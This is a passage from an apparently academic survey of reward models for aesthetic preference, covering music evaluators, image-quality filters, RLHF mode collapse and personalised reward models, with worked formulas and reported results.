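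The same calculation makes the 60% in *MusicRL* look better. If the team members who agreed with users 60% of the time were typical users, the limit on accuracy would be between 60% and 72%.

Models probably do better on Music Arena because its pairs are easier. *MusicRL* compared clips from one generator, while Music Arena compares songs by 17 generators of very different quality. Ma and colleagues also removed failed recordings and votes that called two songs equal or both bad, which excluded some of the hardest cases and left 1,340 of 2,800 records.

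TuneJury predicted 70.9% of 2,035 held-out choices overall, but only 67.4% of those from AIME, a set of crowdworkers' comparisons. On pairs from SongEval, it reached 90.8%. Kim and colleagues built these pairs from songs whose average expert ratings differed by at least half a point, so one song was usually clearly better. Across all the test pairs, accuracy was about 46% when TuneJury gave the two songs nearly equal scores and about 97% when the scores were furthest apart. A large gap between the scores therefore indicates that most people would make the same choice.

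### What "musicality" labels measure

"Musicality" covers several kinds of judgement in these tests. Ma and colleagues' annotators were asked about it directly. Music Arena's visitors said only which song they preferred, but Ma and colleagues count those votes as musicality labels too. In SongEval, musicians rated musicality as one of five qualities.

In Ma and colleagues' data, annotators thought the piece they called more musical also fitted the request better in 82% of cases. Better generators may produce music that is both more musical and closer to the request. But people may also judge a piece to be closer to what they asked for because they like it. Annotators were less confident when their two answers differed.

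Musicality scores predict overall choice moderately well. CMI-RM's musicality score correctly predicts the winner in 73% of Music Arena votes, compared with 50% for guessing. The other votes may reflect personal taste, carelessness, or how well the song suited the visitor's purpose.

Giving TuneJury the written request for a song barely improves its predictions of which song listeners prefer. Kim and colleagues ran it on the 2,035 test pairs with and without the prompts. Its predictions differed on only 169 pairs, of which it got 89 right with the prompt and 80 without. On a separate set of clips, its scores correlated at 0.61 with people's ratings of musicality but only 0.25 with their ratings of how well the music fitted the text. Kim and colleagues can't tell whether listeners care more about musicality or whether it is just easier to detect from a recording.

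### Expert and ordinary listeners

A reward model learns the standards of the people whose judgements it is trained on, so it matters whether experts and other listeners judge alike. They seem to when the differences in quality are large. Kim and colleagues retrained TuneJury without the SongEval pairs, using only the choices of crowdworkers and Music Arena visitors. It still predicted which song professional musicians had rated higher in 81.5% of SongEval test pairs.

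Experts and visitors may disagree more often on closely matched pairs. Two members of the TuneJury team listened to 30 pairs from Music Arena without knowing how visitors had voted. They agreed with each other on 26 pairs, but one agreed with the visitors on 19 and the other on 21. This suggests that people who work on music share a standard that visitors don't always apply, although 30 pairs are too few to be sure. The visitors had requested the music themselves, and may have had a use for it that the researchers didn't know about.

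*SymphonyGen* (He, Nan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of listener more directly. The researchers built a generator of orchestral music, trained it to resemble five pieces of cinematic game music, and adjusted it to avoid dissonance. Then 32 people, ten of whom had a musical background, rated its music and that of two older systems from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

| Average rating for quality | General listeners | Educated listeners |
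|---|---|---|
| SymphonyGen | 3.84 | 3.43 |
| Best older system | 3.34 | 3.27 |
| Excerpts from the training dataset | 3.73 | 3.53 |

General listeners rated SymphonyGen above the older systems by a statistically significant margin, and also above the excerpts from its training dataset. Educated listeners rated those excerpts highest and put SymphonyGen only slightly above the older systems, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked how much they liked the music, general listeners favoured SymphonyGen over the next-best system by 0.73 points and educated listeners by 0.10.

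He and colleagues suggest that educated listeners may tolerate harmonic tension better and pay more attention to structure. If so, a generator that avoids dissonance would appeal to them less. But with only ten educated listeners, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The comparison between systems was also uneven, because some of the older systems' music came from official demonstrations and some from new samples.

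If the difference is real, a developer who trained on general listeners' ratings would conclude that SymphonyGen had surpassed its training data, while one who trained on educated listeners' ratings would not. Hume would have trusted the educated listeners more if their practice had made them better judges, but a developer who wants to please a wide audience has a reason to trust general listeners.

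### Valued qualities and their correlates

A model can predict choices correctly without responding to what people value. Suppose listeners care only about composition, and the better composed of two songs is also the more cleanly produced one in 74% of pairs. A model that responds only to production will then predict 74% of choices correctly, but it will be wrong whenever the better composed song has the rougher recording.

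Something similar may explain part of the results for music. Audiobox Aesthetics, a model from Meta, gives separate scores for production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness. The production quality score alone matched the musicality labels in 73.8% of Ma and colleagues' test pairs, closer to CMI-RM's accuracy than the enjoyment score came. Even the usefulness score matched them in 71.4% of pairs, although many philosophers say aesthetic value is not usefulness. By contrast, when all the clips came from MusicLM, an automatic measure of sound quality did little better than chance. A likely reason is that better generators tend to produce music that is cleaner, more enjoyable and more useful, so scores for different qualities predict the same winners when clips from different generators are compared.

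Reward models' scores also depend on how a particular generator sounds. Kim and colleagues warn that TuneJury may score all the music from a new generator too high or too low, because its timbre and mixing differ from those in the training data. They use a small number of votes to estimate a correction for each generator, then add it to that generator's scores. On votes about newer systems, this worked as well as retraining TuneJury, with about a twenty-fifth of the data. The success of a single correction per generator suggests that part of TuneJury's error came from the generator's sound and not from the merits of individual pieces.

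TuneJury also underrates music made by people. In one dataset, TuneJury and human raters ranked four generators in the same order, but the raters put real music first and TuneJury put it third, behind two versions of the generator MusicGen. Its training data contained few comparisons with real music, and in those, crowdworkers preferred the real recording only about 59% of the time. Kim and colleagues add that votes reflect influences such as a taste for certain genres or instruments, which ratings of musicality leave out. So TuneJury may have learned its annotators' preferences correctly and still misjudge musicality.

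MuseCritic's critiques influence the marks it gives, which got worse when Zhuang and colleagues gave it the critique of a different song. Three experts also reviewed each of 100 critiques, and a majority accepted 96 of them as accurate and grounded in what they could hear. But MuseCritic learned to write critiques from examples by Gemini 3 Pro, which had been given experts' marks for the songs and asked for comments that fitted them. The examples therefore give plausible reasons for the marks, though the experts may have based them on other qualities.

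A better test would change only one quality. A researcher could rearrange the sections of a song so that its climax comes at the wrong moment, but keep the same singer, instruments and mix. If listeners rated the new version lower but the model's score stayed the same, the model would not be responding to that aspect of structure, even if it predicted ordinary choices well.

### Looking for aesthetic concepts inside models

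Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings. *Machine Neuroaesthetics Is Advancing Computational Creativity* (Hu) proposes a field that would study how generative models represent qualities such as beauty, tension, style and novelty, much as neuroaesthetics studies how the brain responds to art. Hu doesn't claim that the models experience any of these qualities.

In the proposed method, researchers first find a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a concept such as tension. They strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the output changes as expected. They then look for the same concept in other models and compare it with judgements from several cultures to see whose taste it reflects. Finally, they use the pattern to guide what the model generates.

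Some evidence suggests that such patterns exist. Hu cites Anthropic's April 2026 report on 171 emotion concepts inside its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The concepts were arranged largely by how pleasant and intense the emotions are, as in a well-known psychological model of human feeling, and changing them altered Claude's behaviour. Other researchers have found patterns for genre, timbre and instrument inside MusicGen and used them to change its music.

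These findings do not yet show that models represent aesthetic value. A model can represent sadness or the sound of a cello without representing what makes a sad cello piece good. A pattern that corresponds to the word "beautiful" may reflect what people usually call beautiful in writing, including their clichés. Hu also acknowledges that different runs of the most popular search method find different sets of patterns in the same model, and that simpler methods often work just as well.

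Hu presents the approach as a solution to the problem of judging machine-made art, but that claim seems too strong. Somebody still has to check the patterns against human responses, and those responses have the same weaknesses as other preference data. If all the annotators favour louder songs, a pattern that matches their judgements may only represent loudness.

The approach could still help to separate valued qualities from their correlates. Suppose researchers found the pattern for production quality inside a music reward model and suppressed it. If accuracy fell from 74% to 55%, most of the model's success would have depended on production. If it fell only to 72%, the model must have been using something else as well. Finding out whether the listeners themselves had chosen by production quality would still take an experiment with listeners.

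## What happens when one learned taste is optimised

A reward model that overrates clean production does little harm while it only ranks finished songs. It can do much more harm if developers use it to select a generator's training data, or train the generator to get higher scores from it. A slight average preference can then determine almost everything the generator produces. Most of the evidence for this comes from images, and some from text.

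### How a small lead takes over

For each prompt $x$, the generator that strikes the best balance between score and penalty in RLHF is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this formula into the objective shows why. For any generator $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

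The first term on the right is the same for every generator. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no other generator does as well as $\pi^*$.

Suppose a generator paints in two styles equally often, and 69% of annotators prefer the first, so its Bradley-Terry score is 0.8 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal generator uses the first style 69% of the time, matching the vote. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first style becomes about 2,981 ($e^{8}$) times as common as the second. A smaller majority would produce the same imbalance at a lower $\beta$.

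| $\beta$ | Output in a style that 69% prefer | Output in a style that 52% prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 69% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99.97% |

The penalty keeps every option's probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which derives the same formula, concludes that this prevents collapse. But in the example with $\beta = 0.1$, a user would see the second style about once in 3,000 images.

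The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores, since dividing both $\beta$ and the scores by ten leaves the best generator unchanged. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports $\beta$ values of 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them, but its reward is a yes-or-no judgement, so the table does not apply to it directly. Training may also end long before the generator reaches the optimum.

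Without any penalty, the best generator produces only the single highest-scoring output, so someone who wanted a hundred different poems would get the same one each time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that producing only one output would be a failure even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

The formula also assumes that training can produce any mixture of outputs, but real generators are more limited. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, with this limitation, a small $\beta$ favours collapse. For example, suppose a generator uses 20 styles equally often and draws hands correctly in 98% of its images, and the reward is 1 for correct hands and 0 otherwise. Ideally, it would keep all 20 styles and stop making mistakes. If training can't achieve that, the alternative may be to use only the one style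 in which 99.5% of hands are correct. Dropping the other 19 styles adds a penalty of $\beta \ln 20$, or about $3\beta$, and raises the expected reward by 0.015. When $\beta$ is below 0.005, the generator with one style therefore scores higher on the objective, although nobody expressed any preference between styles.

### Art that an automatic filter leaves out

Developers can apply a learned taste before training begins, by discarding images that score too low. LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for AI research, built a model for this purpose called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. It estimates, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much people would like an image. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images scoring at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scoring at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on the selected images.

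In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. Of these, 72 were oil paintings, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints and 26 were watercolours. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, accounted for 55 of the 177.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scoring 6.5 or more |
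|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

More than half the Greek and Roman images would fail even the lower threshold of 4.5. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art, but add that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the pattern. It probably explains a large part, because European sculpture and decorative art did hardly better than the art of Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and the low-scoring classical statues are Western too. Comparing only paintings from different cultures would show how much of the gap comes from culture. Whatever the reason for the gap, a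 developer who filters by score would still exclude the African carvings.

The team also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western and modern art. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Only one of 762 works by Picasso reached 6.5, and none of Dalí's 479 or Warhol's 107 did. But 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of city scenes, reached 6.5. Cityscapes were the highest-scoring genre, but these two painters may account for most of its lead. If all their works count as cityscapes, only 3.9% of the remaining cityscapes reached 6.5, about the same as for landscapes.

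Taylor and colleagues traced where the predictor's taste came from. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language website for photography contests, where pictures averaged about 210 votes each. Another 34% were early AI images rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest, which LAION had collected to teach the predictor about text in images. Most images in the last two groups had a single rating. LAION's founder gave each dataset equal weight because the results looked best to him.

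The contest voters also judged each photograph within a contest on a set theme, and contests on themes such as fear drew lower marks. A model that ignores the theme can therefore learn to give frightening pictures low scores. Voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, but the predictor learned only from average scores, which hide that disagreement.

In the formula, filtering changes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If a generator was trained on hardly any abstract paintings, their original probability is low, and a high score can only multiply that low number. The penalty makes this worse by discouraging the generator from moving away from the narrowed range. It is hard to know how far this applies to current generators, because developers now say little about their training data.

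### Asking for an unattractive image

A user may want a picture that most people would dislike. Dada artists used deliberate ugliness to respond to the First World War, and a photographer may blur an image to suggest motion. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models score such images highly when the prompt asks for them.

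Guo and colleagues took 300 captions of ordinary scenes and had a language model rewrite each one to request two to four qualities that a labelling guide treats as faults, such as poor lighting. Image generators made one image from the original caption and another from the rewritten one. Guo and colleagues then gave each scorer the rewritten prompt and both images, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the image that better matched the prompt.

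| Scorer | Trained on human preferences? | Picked the better match |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

Several of the reward models started from CLIP or BLIP, which learned only to match pictures with descriptions. Preference training therefore seems to have made these models worse at recognising what the user asked for. HPSv3 picked the correct image less than half the time because it usually chose the more attractive one.

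Judging by the reported figures, the unconventional image was the right answer in roughly nine out of ten pairs or more. A scorer that always chose the uglier picture would have done about as well as CLIP, so the test is better at revealing a bias towards attractive images than at measuring understanding. The right answers also came from another AI model, although it agreed well with human judges (0.80 after correcting for chance). Guo and colleagues overgeneralise when they say that reward models perform very poorly on the test, because PickScore did as well as GPT-5-Chat, a general-purpose model they included for comparison.

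HPSv3's training data may explain its result. Its developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Guo and colleagues object that this process discards the disagreements where unconventional tastes would mainly show up. Filtering out disagreement makes sense if it is mostly error, but much of the variation in people's taste in art is stable and private.

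To check the bias on real pictures, Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate grain, blur, extreme exposure or similar effects. For each photograph, a generator made a clean image of the same subject from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 scored both against a caption that asked for the effect. It scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher when the effect was the look of degraded film. Most of its scores lie between 0 and 15, so both gaps are large.

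Famous paintings also score low. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images typically get between 10 and 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would rank tenth of 12 on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators. This evidence is weaker, because a scorer built to compare generated images and photographs may be unreliable on paintings. Guo and colleagues reply that the scorers can interpret such pictures, because BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly. But BLIP is a different model, so its success does not show that HPSv3 recognised what the paintings depict.

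### Smiling faces

People can value sadness and fear in art, but some reward models penalise both. Guo and colleagues generated images of happy people and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, trying to leave everything else unchanged. They gave scoring models each pair of images with a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the matching image higher 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP. Only the negative images were edited, so slight damage from editing may have lowered their scores. Pairs in which the happy face was the edited one would have tested this.

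Training appears to pass the bias on to generators. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux trained to raise HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts, each with a blank for an emotion, and used BLIP to rate how clearly each face showed the requested emotion.

| Generator | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev (before this training) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
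| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

DanceFlux became better at happy faces and worse at all the others. It also did poorly on the rewritten prompts. In about 64% of cases, its image from the rewritten prompt showed the requested qualities no better than its image from the plain caption.

Other generators show that this outcome is avoidable. Google's Nano Banana followed requests for unattractive images and negative emotions well. When the prompt asked for an unconventional image, its HPSv3 scores fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.1 for DanceFlux. A fall here is a sign that the generator did as the user asked. Google does not publish how it trained Nano Banana, so it is unclear why it can make both conventional and unconventional images. Flux Krea, whose developers trained it on their own taste instead of a general standard, also did better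 than Flux Dev, but it started from an earlier version of the model, which may be why. All these generators date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may follow such prompts better.

### Preference mode collapse

A generator can also lose variety without refusing any particular request. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call it preference mode collapse when a generator's outputs narrow to a few styles that its reward model scores highly. To measure it, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts split equally among four kinds of variety.

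Each prompt names what should vary. The face prompts specify an age, an ethnicity, a gender and a feature such as arched eyebrows. The style prompts name one of 27 art movements, as in a fire hydrant painted in the Rococo style. The layout prompts ask for two to five of some object, and the tonal prompts ask for effects such as muted colours or dim light.

The four measures work differently:

- Face similarity is the average resemblance between pairs of generated faces, so a lower figure means more variety.
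- Style coverage compares the generated images with paintings from WikiArt. It estimates what share of a collection of paintings the images would match as nearest neighbours, then divides by the share that real paintings would match.
- Layout variety is one minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in different images for the same prompt.
- Tonal variety adds up how widely saturation, brightness and contrast vary across images.

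Chen and colleagues trained Flux to raise its HPSv2.1 score by two existing methods, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO (the method behind DanceFlux).

| Measure | Flux before training | After DanceGRPO | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| Face similarity | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
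| Tonal variety | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

Flow-GRPO raised the score most but also lost the most variety. Its style coverage fell by three quarters, and its images for prompts naming different art movements looked much more alike. Its score on a separate test of whether images contain the right objects fell from 0.66 to 0.52. A different aesthetic predictor also rated the new images lower, which suggests that the generator had learned the quirks of one scorer rather than a broader sense of beauty.

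People also noticed the loss. Twenty evaluators saw sets of images from five systems and picked the set that best showed the requested variety. For tonal variety, they chose the original Flux 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Random choices would give each system 20%.

### Bad scores or too much optimisation

A generator's output can narrow because the reward model is wrong about what people value, or because training pushes too hard on a score that is right on average. When HPSv3 ranks a clean image above the grainy photograph that the prompt describes, the reward model alone is at fault, because no generator has been trained. The optimisation is at fault when it turns an accurately scored 69% preference into 99.97% of the output.

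Chen and colleagues mainly blame the reward model. They found that HPSv2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy images even when the prompt asks for minimalism, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of such an image. They then learned a general correction of this kind and trained Flux on the corrected score. The trained model's images were slightly more varied than the original's on all four measures, and evaluators liked them best.

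This comparison is flawed because Chen and colleagues trained their own generator for 20 steps, but DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO for 300. The only other method they ran for 20 steps also kept much of its variety, so shorter training may partly explain why their generator did.

Their other results avoid this problem. When they added CLIP's score to Flow-GRPO's reward and kept training at 300 steps, style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and tonal variety from 0.168 to 0.316. Training length was the same, so the change in the reward must have caused the increases. The same change to DanceGRPO improved results for faces, layout and tone but slightly lowered style coverage. Chen and colleagues also report that adding their correction to DanceGRPO reduced collapse, with the rest of its training unchanged.

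Reward models for text have similar faults. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces some of them to small regularities in the training data, which the models exaggerate. The models were then retrained with added pairs in which the response with the overrated feature loses. This reduced their average miscalibration by 6.9%, but most of the error remained.

A fuller experiment would train the same generator with a biased and a corrected reward model, each at several values of $\beta$, and measure variety after equal amounts of training. If variety fell just as fast with the corrected model, better scores would not be enough to preserve it. The formula predicts some loss of variety even with perfect scores, because one style would still score slightly higher than the others.

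### Sameness in writing

Language models also become less varied after preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how models reuse the same character names, such as Elara in stories by Google's Gemma. It cites Liu's finding that training on example answers preserved variety, while DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true, got answers that all meant the same thing. Sameness is less worrying here than in fiction, because a question with one true answer should get that answer every time.

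Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to annotators. They argue that people systematically favour familiar text, as psychologists would expect from research on familiarity and liking. They report finding this "typicality bias" in preference datasets. If they are right, annotators reward a line for being predictable as well as for being good.

Optimisation makes such a bias much larger. Suppose a generator can end a poem with a familiar line or an equally good unusual one, and originally writes the familiar one 60% of the time. If 55% of annotators choose the familiar line just because it is familiar, its score is 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the familiar line by $e^{2}$, or 7.4, and its share rises from 60% to 92%. The final share reflects both the generator's original tendency to write the familiar line and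 the annotators' preference for it.

Typicality bias is probably not the only cause. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that every stage of training after the first makes a model's answers more concentrated when it is asked for a random draw. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that training models to follow instructions damages their ability to choose at random, even when they can state the right probabilities. For example, a model might correctly state that half of a group prefers tea, but answer "coffee" every time it plays a member. Annotators' preference for familiar text would not obviously cause this, because neither answer is more familiar than the other.

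Different companies' models also resemble one another. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers. The Decoder reports that individual models repeated themselves on such requests, and that models from different companies produced the same ideas and sometimes identical phrases. A reader tired of one model's metaphors may therefore find the same ones in its competitors. Preference training could cause this if annotators everywhere favour similar text, but the models also learn from much of the same writing, and we can't separate the two causes by comparing only finished models.

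### The case for a popular default

A developer could reasonably reply that most users are happy with a conventionally attractive picture, and that a generator has to produce something when the prompt leaves the style open. Suppose 69% of users prefer one style and 31% another, and nobody says which they prefer. A generator that always uses the first style satisfies 69% of users. One that uses each style in proportion to its popularity satisfies only $0.69^2 + 0.31^2$, or 57%, because it often gives people the style they like less.

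The uniform generator's advantage disappears if users see several images and keep the one they like. With four images per request, the varied generator includes at least one in the user's preferred style 92% of the time, while the uniform one still does so 69% of the time. Image generators often show several images, and writers who ask a language model for ideas usually want a list.

Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, but they object when the default overrides what the user has asked for. DivGenBench's prompts also specify a style, so defaulting to popular taste does not excuse failures there either. Another defence is that features such as blur and poor lighting are technical flaws. Guo and colleagues answer that, of the qualities they tested, only lack of clarity could count as a flaw, and that artists use even blur on purpose. They add that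 allowing unusual images need not make conventional ones worse, and cite Nano Banana and GPT-Image as generators that produce both well.

Guo and colleagues also worry that users will adapt to the model's taste, which they call "reversed alignment". Someone who asks for a bleak picture and gets a cheerful one may conclude that her idea was wrong and stop asking. They connect this with Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple measure, such as a step count, replaces the richer value it was meant to serve. Value capture clearly describes a developer who sets out to make beautiful images and ends up chasing a higher HPSv3 score. It is less clear whether it describes users, since Guo and colleagues tested models and not people. A study could follow new users for several months to see whether their requests become more conventional.

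The effect could reinforce itself even if users' tastes stayed the same. If a developer collects the next round of comparisons from the generator's own images, annotators can't vote for a style the generator no longer produces, so the new data would contain almost no evidence that anyone wanted it.

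## Models that keep more than one taste

Generators produce a narrower range of work partly because the reward model gives each work one score for everybody. Developers can keep their preference data and fit a different kind of model to it, such as one that predicts a range of scores for each work or learns each user's taste separately.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled scores follow the Borda count, also proposed reward models that predict a distribution of scores. One version gives each output a mean and a variance. A free-jazz recording that divides listeners and a film theme that most people find pleasant could then have the same mean, with a larger variance for the jazz. But this version assumes a bell curve, so its most likely score for the jazz is a middling one, even if hardly any listener would give it.

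Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, describe a model that can learn several peaks. It works like the image generators that start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears, except that it produces ratings. In training, the system takes a rating $r_0$ that a person gave to a response and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

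As the step number $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls and less of the rating remains in $r_t$. A small network learns to estimate the noise, given $r_t$, $t$ and a language model's encoding of the prompt and response. To rate a new response, it starts with pure noise and removes the noise over ten steps, leaving one plausible rating. Wang and colleagues repeat this 32 times for each response. If people disagree about responses of that kind, the 32 ratings should form separate clusters, perhaps around 1 and 4.

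The main version learned from 569,000 text examples, each rated for some of 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. The team tested it on responses that several people had rated from 0 to 4. About 24% of these had both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The table shows how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones.

| Prediction | Helpfulness | Correctness |
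|---|---|---|
| Diffusion reward model | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| The same overall distribution for every response | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| One score per response | 1.03 | 1.00 |

The diffusion model did best, but an error of 0.8 is still large on a scale from 0 to 4. For correctness, the overall distribution did better on two other measures of distance. The diffusion model predicted several peaks for 63% of the responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point.

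A spread of ratings also doesn't show whether people have different tastes or some of them made mistakes. Ratings of correctness differed by two points or more for 42% of responses, almost as often as ratings of helpfulness (43%), although correctness is not usually a matter of taste.

Pairs contain no ratings, so the version trained on pairs needs invented ones. Wang and colleagues give the chosen response a rating of 0.5 and the rejected one −0.5. A mediocre song that beats bad songs and loses to good ones would therefore receive both ratings, just as a divisive song would. The comparison with repeated human ratings covered only the version trained on real ratings, so it does not show that pairs alone can reveal when people disagree.

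Developers must also decide how to treat the spread in predicted ratings. When the team picks the best of several responses, one of its methods scores each response by $\mu - 0.4\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the response's predicted ratings and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. On tests of correctness with 32 candidates, this raised the average result from 57.6 to 57.8. Penalizing spread makes sense for correctness, but it would count against divisive art. Suppose every listener gives a bland song 6 out of 10, while half give a strange one 10 and half give it 3. The strange song has the higher mean, 6.5, but its standard deviation of 3.5 lowers its score to 5.1, while the bland song's stays at 6.

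By default, Wang and colleagues average the 32 samples and the 19 qualities into one number. Training a generator on that number is no more likely to preserve a minority's favourite style than training it on an ordinary reward model.

### Learning each user's taste

A distribution can show that listeners disagree about free jazz, but not whether a particular listener likes it. To learn that, a developer needs to know which choices came from the same person.

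Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a few of each user's choices to estimate her taste. One network, the encoder, reads these choices and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, $z$. A reward model then takes in both the output and $z$, and predicts her next choice with the Bradley-Terry formula:

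$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A,z) - r(B,z)\big)$$

Nobody tells the system what the numbers in $z$ mean. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choice} \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{her other choices}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ is a fixed starting distribution. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second discourages the encoder from drawing firm conclusions about a user unless they improve the predictions enough.

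In their main test on text, Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who always preferred the more honest answer. They kept only the pairs of answers on which the two users disagreed. Their method predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model and 49.6% for one that predicts a mean and a variance. The other two models scored near 50% because any fixed prediction about such a pair is right for one user and wrong for the other. With four simulated users, the gap was smaller, at 61.5% against 53.5%.

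The method also needs a way to put different users on one scale. Poddar and colleagues found that scores for different values of $z$ came out on very different scales, because comparisons fix only the gaps between scores. This disrupted later training, so they replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that output to others in the data. This puts all users' scores between 0 and 1, but it also makes someone with one passionate favourite look much like someone with a reliable mild preference.

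Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, take a more geometric approach. They use the psychologist Clyde Coombs's ideal point model, in which a person prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal. PAL learns a space of features and a few typical ideals, called prototypes, and represents each user as a mixture of them:

$$a = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k, \qquad P(A \succ B) = h\big(d(B,a)^2 - d(A,a)^2\big)$$

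Here $p_k$ is a prototype, the weights $w_k$ are at least zero and sum to one, $d$ is distance and $h$ is an increasing function. If one direction in the space is musical complexity, a listener's score rises with complexity up to her ideal and then falls. The model can therefore reproduce the inverted U with a different peak for each person. It may work less well for someone who loves both plainchant and drum and bass, since an ideal point between them could be music she dislikes. A second version of PAL eases this problem by letting the ideal depend on the prompt.

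To test PAL on images, Chen, Rege and colleagues added colour filters to pictures from Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of users' choices between generated images. They assumed two groups, one preferring warm tones and the other cool ones, according to the *PAL* project page. When these artificial preferences were strongest, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one shared taste.

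There is little sign that modelling several tastes helped PAL predict real choices. PAL predicted 70.0% of choices on test pairs from Pick-a-Pic that were new to both models, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, an established reward model trained on the same collection. But Chen, Rege and colleagues report that PAL can beat the existing models with a single prototype, so the gain does not depend on separating users. On choices between text summaries, PAL's accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype and 59.5% with ten.

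The data may explain this. Users who labelled the same pair in Pick-a-Pic's training set agreed 94% of the time, and the test set of the collection's first version contained no disagreements. A personal model can gain nothing on pairs where everyone makes the same choice. Chen, Rege and colleagues attribute the agreement to strict instructions to annotators and to a few users who supplied much of the data. They add that ImageReward, another image dataset, used annotators hired partly for agreeing with its researchers.

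### How many choices a new user must make

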